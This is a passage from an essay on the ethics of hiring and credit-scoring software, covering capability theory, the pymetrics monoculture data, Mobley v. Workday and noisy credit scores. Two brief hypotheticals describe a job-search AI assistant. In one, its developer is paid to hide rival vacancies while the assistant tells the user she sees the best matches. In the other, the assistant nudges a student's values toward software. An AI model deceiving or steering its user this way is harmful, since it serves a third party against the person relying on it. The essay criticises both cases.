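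*Measuring Justice in Machine Learning* (Lundgard, 2020) proposes choosing the capabilities through a participatory and democratic process. That seems more suitable for a regulator than for a single employer. Rejected applicants, who most need a say, would still be hard to include because they share no workplace and may not know that software screened them.

### Are more options always better?

Wall rejects the proposal that people should have option sets that are as *robust* as possible, meaning that they contain many varied options. One of his reasons is that people also need to be able to close off options. A couple who marry give up some future possibilities, but making a binding commitment is one way of leading a life on one's own terms. He also thinks the quality of an option set depends both on how worthwhile its options are and on how worthwhile they seem to the person. She cannot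 lead her life on her own terms if none of her options appeals to her, however good they are.

London and Heidari accept that adding options may achieve little. A voice-controlled speaker lets its owner play music without picking up a phone, but for most people this does not improve their basic capabilities or advance their life plans. But the two conditions cannot show when added options do harm, because both hold whenever every life in Q is still in Q′. Suppose a job app adds a stream of tempting one-day jobs, and Ana keeps taking them instead of applying for permanent work. Every life she had before is still open to her, so the app passes, even if she never pursues the one she values most. The model can describe her mistake as acting on u instead of v, but neither condition tests for it.

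A list of basic options has the opposite weakness. Wall discusses proposals to guarantee everyone choices in key areas such as occupation, close relationships and politics. This could leave Wall's family farmer with a wide choice of occupations but no farm. Yet protecting vital options like the farm can make it harder for new ways of life to emerge. If insurers had to keep posts for experienced clerks, Ana would be safer, but a school-leaver would find it harder to start.

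### Refusing someone for her own good

Focusing on capabilities instead of functionings is partly a way to avoid paternalism. A society can make sure everyone is able to take time off without stopping someone who loves her job from working long hours.

Paternalism may return if an organisation thinks it knows what somebody would choose. London and Heidari adapt an example in which a woman is so absorbed in a conversation that she steps onto the wrong train, and her friend pulls her off. Pulling her off is justified because the friend knows where she wants to go, she is unaware of her mistake, there is no time to explain, and a tug on the arm is a small burden compared with a journey in the wrong direction. If any of these conditions were missing, the friend would need to leave the decision to the woman.

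Suppose the insurer's program predicts that Ana would be unhappy in the job and leave, and the company says it turned her down for her own good. The company had plenty of time to show her the prediction and let her decide, and it knows little about what makes her happy. It might still have a reason to refuse her for its own sake, since replacing staff is expensive, but then it should give that reason instead of saying the refusal was for her own good.

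### Measuring what people could have done

An observer who sees that Ana is not a claims clerk cannot tell from that whether she could have been one. To judge that, the observer would have to know about her skills, her family duties, the local transport and her chances with other employers. An insurer that collected all this information would intrude on its applicants' lives. Even with the information, the observer would have to compare different capabilities, and Sen admitted that combining them in an index was a serious problem. Walby, in *Sen and the Measurement of Justice and Capabilities*, discusses the difficulties in theory and practice, using the work of the United Nations' development agency and Britain's equality commission.

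London and Heidari see their model mainly as a shared vocabulary for engineers and ethicists, and do not intend it to automate compliance. Lundgard thinks it matters whether the public can understand and check a measure of justice. Income is easy to understand and check, but it doesn't show what people can do with their money. A regulator could perhaps use a rough indicator, such as the proportion of experienced clerks who get at least one interview in their own trade within six months of starting to look. This could show that a whole group was losing access to its trade, though it would not reveal any one person's capability.

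### Assistants that choose what to show

The model is easier to apply when a system works for the person it affects. Suppose Ana asks an AI assistant to find her a job, and it goes through 400 vacancies and shows her six. London and Heidari treat information about vacancies as a resource, so the assistant may increase her freedom by finding a job she would have missed. But it may also reduce her freedom if she relies on it and it leaves out a claims job she would have found herself. She has then in effect lost that job, although the employer would still consider her.

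Any useful assistant has to leave things out, so leaving out 394 vacancies is not wrong in itself. London and Heidari call it deception when someone shapes the information available to a person to get her to choose what suits the deceiver and not her. The assistant's developer would be deceiving Ana if it took money from a recruitment agency to hide rival vacancies while telling her she was seeing the best matches. London and Heidari also warn that firms controlling access to jobs could coerce users into handing over sensitive data. Relying on an assistant makes people more vulnerable to its faults, so a mistake that would be trivial for an occasional user may be serious for someone who no longer searches any other way.

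Ji argues that this view of assistance assumes a settled life plan. People often make their biggest decisions while still working out what they want. Ji uses the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit's idea of *opting*, in which a person faces a life-changing and often irreversible decision as her own, aware of the life she is giving up. In *converting*, someone coerces her into a new outlook. In *drifting*, she commits herself through small steps without noticing where they lead.

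Ji describes an *illusion of opting*, in which a person seems to be making a momentous choice of her own but is really converting or drifting, because an AI system has already made one path look sensible or attainable. Ji's example is a student who chooses computer science because AI seems to make the degree valuable, while AI is also changing the junior jobs the degree used to lead to.

In the model, this difficulty concerns v, which represents a person's values. Suppose a student cannot decide between nursing and music. For a year her assistant keeps suggesting software courses, and she comes to want a career in software above all else. By then she has missed her chance to train as a nurse. Condition 2 fails by her old values, because she has lost a life she ranked among the best, but it holds by her new ones. London and Heidari treat v as fixed and leave changes in it for later work, so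 we cannot use their model to decide which verdict to accept.

Ji wants AI systems to protect people's *meta-capacity*, the socially supported ability to form, test, revise and contest their goals. The idea comes from the anthropologist Arjun Appadurai, who argued that people learn to aspire through role models, institutions and chances to experiment, which are very unequally distributed. Ji says systems should make clear what prediction cannot settle, including what living a particular future would be like, and should fit their advice to the user's circumstances, such as how well she could recover from a mistake. Ji also calls on institutions to offer second chances when a path that AI helped to set fails, and to help people return to the alternatives they gave up.

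Parents, teachers and careers advisers also shape what young people want, and Ji accepts that some of this influence is unavoidable. The particular worry about AI is that it may offer a finished plan before a person has had time to try out her own half-formed ideas. Ji does not test whether assistants do this more often than a confident relative does. The objection is also weak in Ana's case, because she formed her plan over fifteen years of doing the work.

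Ji's argument is also less damaging to Condition 1 than to Condition 2. London and Heidari base the first condition on everybody's interest in being able to form, pursue and revise a life plan, and their list of basic capabilities includes practical reason. They could therefore accept much of what Ji says about people who are still deciding. For example, an assistant for students might keep reminding them of application deadlines for the courses they had not chosen, so that they could still change their minds.

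### Opportunities that depend on goodwill

Suppose the insurer's director overrules the score and hires Ana. She now has the life she values most, and the insurer has met both conditions. But her contract lets the director dismiss her whenever he likes, so she laughs at his jokes and does not complain about unpaid overtime. The two conditions compare her options before and after an interaction, so they do not cover a power that nobody has used. London and Heidari define domination partly as power over another person's choices, but they say it breaches their conditions when the dominating party uses that power.

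Some scholars think that freedom in the capability approach closely resembles republican freedom. Whether it does depends on how secure an opportunity must be to count as real. In *Capabilities as Substantive Opportunities and the Robustness of Conversion Factors*, Byskov, Kramm and Östlund argue that a person has real freedom to do something only if nothing and no one impedes her. As long as the director is friendly, he does not seem to impede Ana. A stricter standard could count her opportunity as real only if she would still have it after his mood changed.

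Requiring security in this sense would bring the two ideals closer, but they would still differ. Ana's job might be equally insecure because the office stands on a flood plain, but the risk of flooding would not mean that anyone dominates her. A republican would say that her dependence on the director is objectionable in a way that dependence on the weather is not.

Wall gives a reason to care about that difference even if we care only about the quality of a person's options. Suppose a stranger tells a driver that her car is likely to be damaged if she parks in a certain place. She takes this as a threat, then learns that he was warning her about building work overhead. She loses the parking space either way. Wall thinks an unjustified threat makes her options worse than a natural obstacle would, because it casts a shadow over the ones she has left. The effect is small when the threat comes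 from a passing stranger, but it can be large when it comes from an employer or a spouse. He considers it vanishingly small in most people's dealings with a distant government.

The vendor could do more damage to Ana's career than the director could, though by that reasoning she should mind the director's power more because she sees him every day. If the vendor changes its program next month, other insurers may start rejecting her, and she will then find it harder to stand up to the director. A notice period, a right of appeal and advance warning of changes to the score would not create any other jobs for her, but they would make her current job secure enough for her to sign a lease near the office or arrange care for her father.

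## Does hiring software shut the same people out everywhere?

Ana's twenty insurers are imaginary, but Creel and Hellman think real applicants could end up in her position. They also think this could be wrong even if none of the individual refusals was wrong.

Their argument starts with a single firm that interviews only people whose phone numbers end in an even digit. The rule is silly and the firm will miss out on good staff, but it doesn't wrong the people it turns away, because nobody has a right to have a firm pursue its own interests efficiently. An applicant might have a complaint if the firm had advertised other criteria and she had relied on them, or if it had rejected her because of her race. But then the wrong would be misleading her or discriminating against her, not the arbitrariness of the rule.

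If every firm adopts the same rule, people with odd phone numbers cannot work in the trade. This is *systemic exclusion*, in which one person loses many opportunities because the deciders use the same or similar systems. Creel and Hellman think that a harm this large needs a justification. The phone rule has none, since it does not help the firms. An accurate rule does help firms meet their aims, but that may not be enough to justify shutting someone out of a trade. They do not settle which moral theory best explains the wrong, but their candidates include Raz's idea of an adequate range of options and Sen's capabilities.

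A hiring program can cause systemic exclusion and still pass the usual fairness tests. Suppose it wrongly rejects 5 per cent of qualified women and 5 per cent of qualified men. Its error rates are equal, but if every employer uses it, it rejects the same qualified people everywhere they apply.

Breaking up a dominant vendor might not solve the problem, because rival vendors often train their programs on similar records. If three graduates of a small college happened to do badly in a job, and every vendor's data include them, several programs may learn to give lower scores to everyone from that college.

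### Ten employers and one score

Suppose ten employers each reject 60 per cent of applicants, and everyone applies to all ten. If the employers judge independently, the share of applicants whom all ten reject is:

0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.006, or about 0.6 per cent

If all ten employers use the same score and cut-off, as Ana's twenty insurers might, every employer rejects the same 60 per cent of applicants and accepts the other 40 per cent. Applicants get four acceptances on average whether or not the employers share a score, because each employer still accepts 40 per cent. An auditor who checked the employers one at a time would therefore see no difference.

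The same calculation works for cases in between, if we assume that the separate scores are independent and that equal numbers of employers use each one.

| Separate scores among the ten employers | Applicants whom all ten reject | Average acceptances |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.6% | 4 |
| 5 | 7.8% | 4 |
| 2 | 36% | 4 |
| 1 | 60% | 4 |

A second vendor helps, but a market with two vendors is still much more like a market with one than a market with ten.

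Independence is a useful benchmark but not an ideal. Ten careful managers who never spoke to one another would still often agree, because some people are better at claims work than others. A high rate of repeated rejection could therefore come from a shared mistake or from a shared and accurate judgement, and we can't tell which from the rate alone.

### Three million applicants

In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, including Creel, looked for systemic exclusion in the records of one vendor, pymetrics. The records cover 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. They run from December 2018 to December 2022, so the findings are about the software of those years.

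Applicants to these employers played 12 or 16 online games, which pymetrics designed to measure traits such as trust, planning ability and willingness to take risks. For each client, the company trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the role from random people in its database. The model scored each applicant between 0 and 1, and the company recommended those above 0.5. On average, 58.2 per cent of a position's applicants passed. Bommasani and colleagues had no records of what employers did next, but they think employers very probably rejected the rest. The average position attracted 2,404 applications, which is too many for people to read.

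American regulators use the four-fifths rule to look for *adverse impact*. They may investigate if one group's pass rate is less than 80 per cent of the highest group's and the gap is too large to be due to chance. Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 58.3 per cent of applications from white people, 56.8 per cent from Hispanic people, 53.3 per cent from Asian people and 52.5 per cent from Black people. The Black rate is about 90 per cent of the white rate, so these totals give regulators no reason to investigate.

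The results look worse position by position, which is how American guidelines assess discrimination. Among positions with enough data, 10.62 per cent had an adverse impact on Black applicants and 5.32 per cent on Asian applicants. Many of these positions were popular, and they received 25.87 per cent of all applications from Black people and 14.74 per cent of those from Asian people. If the software had recommended both groups for these positions at the rate of the most successful group, another 11,513 applications from Black people and 29,320 from Asian people would have passed.

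Pooling the positions hides this because gaps in different jobs can cancel out. If a vendor recommended only men as doctors and only women as nurses, its totals for men and women could still be equal. The disparities are surprising because the games did not overtly contain demographic information and pymetrics tried to remove bias from every model. Adverse impact is a reason to investigate, not proof that an employer broke the law. The true extent of adverse impact may be greater because about 62 per cent of applicants did not report belonging to any of the four groups.

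### How often everyone said no

Among people who applied for four positions, 10 per cent got no recommendation, as did 4 per cent of those who applied for ten. If every position had independently rejected 41.8 per cent of applicants, the overall average, the figures would have been about 3 per cent and 0.02 per cent. Bommasani and colleagues made a more careful comparison using each position's own rejection rate, and also found more repeated rejection than chance would produce, however many applications people had made.

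The 4 per cent figure represents only about twenty people, because just 522 applicants made exactly ten applications. The figure for four applications is more reliable, because it covers 35,712 people, about 3,600 of whom were rejected every time. Most applicants (84 per cent) applied only once, so their records contain no evidence about repeated rejection.

One cause was that pymetrics stored each person's results and reused them for 330 days. If two models gave similar weight to the same games, they would tend to reject the same people. Some employers shared a model, so anyone it rejected at one employer was certain to be rejected at the other. There were 42 shared models, but few applicants were assessed by the same one at two employers.

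For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies between 2019 and 2021. Some of these companies probably used screening software, but not all from one vendor. Repeated rejection was close to what independent decisions would produce. Among invented applicants with four applications, 28.9 per cent heard from nobody, compared with the 33.3 per cent expected if the companies had decided independently. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the extra repeated rejection at pymetrics may be specific to systems in which one provider assesses everybody.

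That may be right, but the two groups differ in ways that could also explain the result. Kline and his colleagues designed their résumés to be equally appealing, so employers had little reason to agree about who was best. The people who played the games were real and presumably differed in ability. Real people also stop applying once they find work, so employers had probably kept turning down a large share of those who reached ten applications. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent measure of how good the applicants were or how accurate the models were, so the records don't show how many of the people who failed repeatedly deserved to pass.

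### Applying for everything

An applicant rejected for four jobs might have been accepted for others. Researchers usually cannot check this, because nobody knows how an employer would have judged a person who never applied. But a stored model always produces the same output for the same data, so Bommasani and colleagues could ask pymetrics to run applicants' data through models for jobs they had not applied for. They obtained results for 939 randomly chosen applicants on 495 models.

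Each of the 939 would have received at least 52 recommendations, or about 11 per cent of the total. So on this evidence, the software did not shut anyone out everywhere.

People don't apply for 495 jobs, however, and these models were built over several years for employers in many countries and industries. Bommasani and colleagues therefore ran a more realistic version, in which each person could apply only for jobs that shared at least one applicant with a job they had actually applied for. This left the average person with 145 models to choose from. People then needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected every time below 0.1 per cent, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

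Sending fifteen extra applications is a real burden, though not an enormous one for someone free to take any of those jobs. Somebody like Ana may be unable to send them, because there may not be 25 employers of claims clerks within reach of her home. A recommended applicant must also still be chosen by the recruiter, who may prefer any of the hundreds of others who passed.

### Does a shared system leave more people without work?

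In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) defend shared systems against most of these worries. They call a field a *monoculture* when everyone in it decides with the same algorithm, and a *polyculture* when deciders use different ones. They argue from models and simulations and do not discuss the pymetrics records, so their replies are worth checking against those records.

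The monoculture argument starts from the assumption that rejection by one employer means rejection by all, but employers that share a ranking can still hire different people. Suppose they hire one after another. The first takes the person at the top, the second takes the runner-up, and so on. If there are 90 jobs and 100 candidates, ten people end up without work, the same number as if every employer had its own ranking. In the example of the ten employers, 40 per cent of applicants passed everywhere, but each of them can accept only one job. Employers with unfilled posts would have to lower their cut-offs and consider people they had rejected.

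This reply still stands as a claim about the number of jobs. The pymetrics records contain recommendations, not hires, so they give no reason to think that shared software raises unemployment. But the reply is less reassuring for applicants below the cut-off, because the jobs go to other people. The average position had 2,404 applicants, of whom 58.2 per cent passed. That gave the employer about 1,400 recommended candidates, so it had no need to consider anyone else unless it was hiring on a huge scale.

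Hedden and Raghavan also doubt that getting past the screening stage matters much to somebody who doesn't get the job. Creel has argued in later work that an applicant has a chance only if a human will consider her application. Hedden and Raghavan answer that a sports team that misses the play-offs still had a chance of the title when the season began. They are right that a recommendation is worth little by itself, especially when 1,400 other people have one. But a team starts each season with a clean record, while someone who did badly in the screening games in January carried those results into every application until December.

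### Do the same groups and people lose out?

A shared algorithm with a bias against some group could exclude everyone in that group, but it seems unlikely that ninety separate algorithms would all have the same bias. Hedden and Raghavan point out that in a polyculture, people can be rejected everywhere without being at the bottom of anyone's list. If ninety employers each hire a different favourite, the candidate they all rank second gets no job.

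In a smaller example, Ana, Ben and Cara compete for two jobs, and we know nothing about how the algorithms will rank them. A single shared ranking has six possible orders, and Ana is last in two of them, so her risk of getting no job is one in three. Two separate rankings have 36 possible combinations, and she gets no job in 12 of them, which is also one in three. Separate systems would be safer if we knew that any algorithm we might choose was extremely biased against one group or another, while a shared system would be safer if we knew that none was.

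The new data do not refute this. They show adverse impact at one vendor but not how the same applicants would have fared with many vendors. Kline and his colleagues found discrimination against distinctively Black names in 7 per cent of the jobs in their experiment, so bias also occurs among employers without a common vendor, although the two figures measure different things. The new data also support one of Hedden and Raghavan's arguments for monoculture, that bias is easier to find when decisions come from one source, since researchers could study 156 employers at once because a single company held the records.

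A shared system might leave the same people without work year after year. Hedden and Raghavan reply that any decent algorithm takes account of new qualifications and recent performance. Separate systems can also shut out the same person repeatedly, even when their rankings change. Suppose two employers have one job each. One ranks Ana first, Ben second and Cara third, and the other ranks them in reverse. Ana and Cara get the jobs. If both employers reverse their rankings the next year, Ana and Cara are hired again and Ben is still left out. The published pymetrics results don't include people's employment from year to year, so they can't show whether a shared system keeps the same people out of work.

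The data fit less well with what Hedden and Raghavan say about people's ability to improve their prospects. One objection to a central platform is that it scores people once and for all, so they cannot learn from a rejection and do better next time. Hedden and Raghavan say this objection attacks a caricature, but the pymetrics system was close to that caricature. Applicants could not replay the games for 330 days, so getting a certificate or practising for interviews would not have changed their results. Applying for more jobs did help, but as Hedden and Raghavan say, people with more money can usually apply for more jobs, so a system that rewards persistence also tends to favour wealthier people.

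### What a shared system fails to learn

Hedden and Raghavan take more seriously the objection that a monoculture wastes information. Many separate judges often do better together than one judge of the same quality, because their mistakes partly cancel out. In a simulation with 1,000 candidates, separate systems hired better people than one ordinary system did, but a single system that averaged all their estimates did slightly better still. This defence of monoculture depends on someone collecting and combining all that information, which Hedden and Raghavan admit may not be practical.

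Hedden and Raghavan find a related objection the most compelling. An algorithm that always picks whoever looks best today learns nothing about the people it passes over. If a good candidate makes a poor first impression, a shared system may never consider her again, while one of several separate systems might. Hedden and Raghavan prove a version of this for a simple choice between two options with unknown rewards, where groups that learn separately are more likely, over a long enough period, to produce the evidence that identifies the better option. Employers have to try different candidates to some extent because they cannot all hire the same person, but in the simulations separate systems still did better than an ordinary shared one.

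The pymetrics records can't be used to test either objection, because they don't show how well anybody did the job. The second objection is particularly relevant to autonomy, because starting a career depends on an employer taking a chance on someone with a thin or unusual record. If no employer in a trade does this, newcomers can't enter it, even if every score is a reasonable guess.

### Comparisons with human recruiters

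Software may shut people out, but so do recruiters, whose mistakes can also follow a pattern. Hedden and Raghavan cite research in which hiring managers overrated attractive people and underrated those with foreign accents. Someone with a strong accent could therefore fail interviews with twenty managers who had never met. The experiment by Kline and his colleagues could not detect these biases because its invented applicants had no faces or voices.

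The older research that Bommasani and colleagues review is mixed. They cite work by Bo Cowgill, and by Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li, as evidence that employers who follow an algorithm's recommendations may find better or less conventional candidates. But they also cite Moa Bursell and Lambros Roumbanis, who found in 2024 that managers at a large company discriminated more when they used algorithmic recommendations than when they judged alone. How a company combines algorithmic recommendations with managers' judgment seems to matter a great deal.

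The number of applications also matters. Alessandro Fabris and colleagues (2026) found that recruiters with fewer applications shortlisted people from the bottom half of a ranking between 18 and 31 per cent of the time. A low rank is a disadvantage in those conditions, but it doesn't necessarily rule a candidate out. With more than two thousand applications, a recruiter has little opportunity to disagree with the software.

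The design of the algorithm can also widen access. In 2026 Li and colleagues used interview and hiring records from a Fortune 500 company to compare several ways of choosing candidates. According to Hedden and Raghavan, an algorithm that gave extra credit to candidates whose estimated quality was more uncertain selected a more diverse group than algorithms that ranked people by estimated quality alone, because the estimates for candidates from minority backgrounds were more uncertain. The study compared algorithms with each other, not with people, but it suggests that employers who want to give unfamiliar candidates a chance can build that into the software.

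### Separate systems and lotteries

Shomik Jain and colleagues (2024) argue for *algorithmic pluralism*, in which people face a variety of systems and so have more than one route to an opportunity. The table for the ten employers shows how much this could help, but its figures assume that the systems are independent. Programs from different companies can make similar mistakes if they learn from similar data, so a regulator who only counted vendors might think a market was more varied than it is. Variety also costs money, because each vendor must collect data and build and check its own models. Small vendors may do this badly.

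Creel and Hellman prefer to add randomness to the selection itself. Suppose 1,000 people apply for work and ten of them are well qualified. One program identifies all ten except Ana, and another identifies all ten except Ben. Each makes one mistake in 1,000, so an employer has no reason to prefer either. If twenty employers all use the first program, all twenty reject Ana. If each employer instead tosses a coin to decide which program to use for her, the chance that all twenty reject her is about one in a million, and the employers lose no accuracy.

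The benefit is much smaller when the available programs mostly agree. If 95 out of 100 equally good programs would reject Ana, and each of the twenty employers picks one at random, she still has a 36 per cent chance of being rejected by all of them. Similarly, in the pymetrics simulation, twenty models drawn at random from the 495 would all reject the least successful applicant about one time in ten.

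Randomness has other drawbacks. Ana might reasonably feel insulted to learn that she was denied an interview at random, and an employer would find it harder to tell her what to improve. If the number of jobs is fixed, improving her chances also reduces someone else's. Hedden and Raghavan describe Creel as answering that people could reasonably reject a system that always excludes them if a cheap alternative would reduce that exclusion rather than merely move it to other people.

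Hedden and Raghavan are not convinced that fairness requires a lottery. The philosopher John Broome thinks that people with competing claims to something should each get a chance in proportion to the strength of their claim. Even on that view, an ordinary ranking may be fairer than a lottery with the wrong odds. If Ana's claim to a job entitles her to a 90 per cent chance and Ben's entitles him to 10 per cent, giving Ana the job is closer to those odds than tossing a coin. This is a good argument against choosing randomly among people whose claims clearly differ. It is much weaker when two equally accurate programs disagree about who is better, because then nobody knows whose claim is stronger.

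Limited randomisation therefore seems worth trying. Employers could use it only for applicants near the cut-off, or only where several programs perform equally well. Some steps that Bommasani and colleagues recommend could come first. They want auditors to measure adverse impact for each position, agencies to monitor how many employers depend on the same vendor, and legislators to consider giving researchers access to vendors' records. New York City already requires bias audits of hiring software, but its guidance appears to let auditors merge data from many employers, which would hide the disparities that appeared at pymetrics.

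### Mobley v. Workday

The best-known legal challenge to shared hiring software is still at an early stage, and no court has decided whether the software discriminates. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in February 2023. According to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), he alleges he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's tools and was rejected every time, at least once within hours. Workday denies wrongdoing and says its tools assess qualifications, while its customers decide how to sort and reject applicants.

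A federal judge in California, Rita Lin, allowed the case to go ahead in July 2024 (Fisher Phillips, *Job Applicant Seeks to Expand AI Workplace Screener Lawsuit*). She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but kept most of those based on disparate impact (Bloomberg Government, *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, 2025). Disparate impact occurs when a practice that looks neutral disadvantages a protected group.

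In May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval for applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim together. The *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) applied a low standard, close to asking whether the allegations were plausible, and its main effect was to let other applicants be notified of the case. Workday had argued that it does not recommend anybody. Lin replied that one of its tools rates the match between an applicant and a job as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low", and that a low rating could count as denying a recommendation. The complaint also alleges that Workday's screening tools incorporate pymetrics. At the hearing, Workday's lawyers said, without offering evidence, that the tool in question only connects employers to other companies' products.

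In June 2026, according to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, Lin let the applicants proceed with claims under California law, which can make a vendor directly liable if it acts as an employer's agent. She dismissed a new claim about Asian American applicants because it went beyond the changes she had allowed. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reported on 6 July that she had also refused to let Workday immediately appeal a ruling that job applicants can bring disparate impact claims under the federal age discrimination law.

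In September, the applicants asked for permission to represent everyone affected. Workday opposed this on 10 November and also asked Lin to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises Workday's argument that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of those people. Workday also says the applicants describe the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. A hearing on both requests is due on 9 March 2027.

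Workday's comparison is a reasonable challenge, but the rate at which each group of employers rejected similar applicants would be more informative. Mobley's own record is also hard to interpret. According to a Workday witness's figures, which the applicants cite and BIN 1230 reports, people submitted more than 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting system in 2024 and employers made more than 27 million offers, or roughly one for every thirteen applications. If all applicants were alike and all decisions independent, about one person in 2,700 would still get no offers from a hundred applications. A long run of rejections is therefore a good reason to investigate, but weak evidence about its cause.

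Discrimination law also covers only part of what worries Creel and Hellman. Mobley has a case because he belongs to groups it protects. If a program repeatedly misjudged a young white man with no disability because of an accident in its training data, he could be turned down for just as many jobs and have no claim of this kind. Federal agencies may also do less about disparate impact, since President Trump ordered them in April 2025 to stop using the theory in civil rights enforcement.

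### Four judgements on the evidence

Pymetrics doesn't seem to have manipulated anyone in the pymetrics records. Some applicants may not have known that a game measured their willingness to take risks, but the company was collecting information about them, not steering their choices. A ban on manipulation would therefore leave all the rejection rates unchanged.

Defenders of negative liberty can use Carter's measure of freedom here, at least if a refusal counts as prevention. The measure depends partly on whether the same person is refused repeatedly, so it would reflect the fact that 10 per cent of people with four applications were refused every time. But it would do so whether the model behind the refusals was careless or accurate, and most liberals would still defend each employer's freedom to choose its own staff. They could more easily support rules for vendors, such as a limit on how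 long a company may reuse a person's results.

Republican theorists would ask who controlled those results. Under the company's rules, one set of games counted in every application for 330 days, even if the applicant had been ill when she played them. If pymetrics could change that rule or its models whenever it liked, and applicants had no way to challenge either, it had considerable unchecked power over them. Pettit holds that only an agent can dominate, and the 156 employers had no common plan, so they are harder to accuse of domination. The Workday case shows why applicants need a way to challenge their scores. The vendor says that employers make the decisions, so an applicant who disputes a score may find that nobody accepts responsibility for it.

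The capability approach fits the simulation best. Rerunning the models partly solves the problem of measuring what people could have done, and shows that all 939 applicants could have got past the software somewhere. Whether that was a real opportunity depends on where the jobs were, when they were open and whether the person wanted that kind of work. For a clerk with fifteen years in claims, 52 recommendations from warehouses, banks and law firms on several continents might be worth less than two from insurers in her own town. A regulator with access to a vendor's models could run the same test for a single trade and region to find out how many experienced people the software would reject at every employer there.

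## Can a person refused credit find a way back in?

A lender can usually approve one borrower without turning another away, whereas an employer with one post must reject all but one applicant, however fairly it chooses. A mistaken refusal of credit is therefore harder to excuse than a mistaken refusal of a job, and it makes more sense to ask what the applicant could do to reverse it.

### Where credit scores count

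A credit score estimates how likely a person is to default, mainly from her record of borrowing and repaying. Landlords, insurers and employers use these scores as well as lenders, as Blattner and Nelson note in *How Costly is Noise?* (2021). Phone companies use them too. An Austrian phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check, according to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union. Her credit score was good, according to the blog post *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025).

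A low credit score can limit several kinds of options at once. A person without a phone contract or a fixed address will also find it harder to look for work, which she needs to improve her score.

Some people have no credit score at all. *Technical correction and update to the CFPB's credit invisibles estimate* (Kambara and Luce, 2025), written for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the American regulator, puts the share of American adults with no credit record in December 2020 at 2.7 per cent, or about 7 million people. Another 9.8 per cent had a record too old or too sparse for a common scoring model to use, bringing the total to one adult in eight.

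The bureau had earlier estimated that 25.9 million people had no record in 2010, a figure researchers still repeat. The corrected number is 13.5 million, because the old data left out people whose records contained only closed accounts, debts in collection or deferred student loans. But most of these people had no score either, so the correction hardly changed the total number without a score in 2010, which was about 43 million.

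### Thin files and noisy scores

A credit file is *thin* if it covers few loans or few years. Blattner and Nelson studied the credit reports of 50 million Americans and found that a widely used score, VantageScore 3.0, was 7 to 9 per cent worse at predicting default for minority or low-income mortgage applicants than for others. They measured accuracy as the chance that a randomly chosen person who defaulted had a worse score than a randomly chosen person who did not. For applicants who did not get a mortgage, they looked at defaults on other debts, such as car loans.

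Blattner and Nelson trained separate models for each group, but this barely narrowed the gap between the groups, even when the models used machine learning and hundreds of details from the credit reports. About half of the gap came from differences in the credit files, such as how many loans they covered and for how long.

A simplified version of their model of lending shows how this hurts a good borrower. A sensible lender that knows a score is unreliable will give it less weight and rely more on the average applicant:

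estimate = w × score + (1 − w) × average

The weight w is between 0 and 1 and is higher when the score is more reliable. Suppose the average is 50, the lender approves anyone with an estimate above 60, and two women each deserve and receive a score of 75. One has a long file, so w is 0.8, her estimate is 0.8 × 75 + 0.2 × 50 = 70, and she gets the loan. The other has a thin file, so w is 0.3, her estimate is 57.5, and she is refused. The lender has made a reasonable guess from poor information. Noise can also help people. If the cut-off were 40, someone who deserved a score of 25 would be refused with a long file (an estimate of 30) but approved with a thin one (42.5).

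Blattner and Nelson estimate that the noise in minority applicants' credit scores varied 2.2 times as much as the noise in other applicants' scores. If the scores had been equally precise, the gap in mortgage approvals would have shrunk by up to half. They also warn that the problem can perpetuate itself, because someone who cannot borrow adds nothing to her credit file, so her score is just as uncertain the next time she applies. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) considers whether a lender might break discrimination law by flagging uncertain predictions, since these may be more common for groups with incomplete credit histories.

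### Has automation made lending fairer?

The older evidence is mixed. In *Predictably Unequal?*, Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) used data on American mortgages to compare traditional statistical models with machine learning. In Goldsmith-Pinkham's summary, Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from the new methods. Fuster and colleagues found that approvals would probably rise in every group, but average prices could rise for Black and Hispanic borrowers. So more accurate prediction can give some people a loan they could not get before while making loans more expensive for some people who could already borrow.

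A study of emergency loans during the pandemic was more encouraging. *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access* (Howell, Kuchler and colleagues, 2024) found that Black-owned firms got their loans mainly from automated online lenders, especially in areas with high racial animus. When traditional banks automated their processing, they lent more to Black-owned firms. These firms had been least likely to get loans from small and mid-sized banks, where, according to NBER's *Racial Disparities in Paycheck Protection Program Lending* (2021), personal judgement had the most influence. The study is good evidence that automating the paperwork can keep prejudice out of lending. But we can learn little from it about credit scores, because the government guaranteed the loans and lenders did not need to predict who would default.

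*Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) audited the risk model behind 79,251 personal loans that an American online platform made in 2019 without human involvement. Loans priced correctly for risk should be about equally profitable across groups. Loans to women earned 9.1 per cent a year and loans to men 8.3 per cent, which suggests that women paid too much for the risk they posed. Loans to Black borrowers earned 7.7 per cent, while those to white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers earned between 8.3 and 8.8 per cent, so Black borrowers seem to have paid too little.

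The platform's pursuit of higher returns from riskier borrowers does not explain the pattern. Men and Black borrowers were among the riskier groups, so their loans should have earned more. Coots and colleagues could not see the platform's scores, so they built a similar model from the same data, leaving out race and gender. It overestimated women's risk and underestimated Black borrowers' risk. Including race and gender corrected both errors, but would also have raised women's approval rate by 1.5 percentage points and cut Black applicants' rate by 3 points. American law forbids including them.

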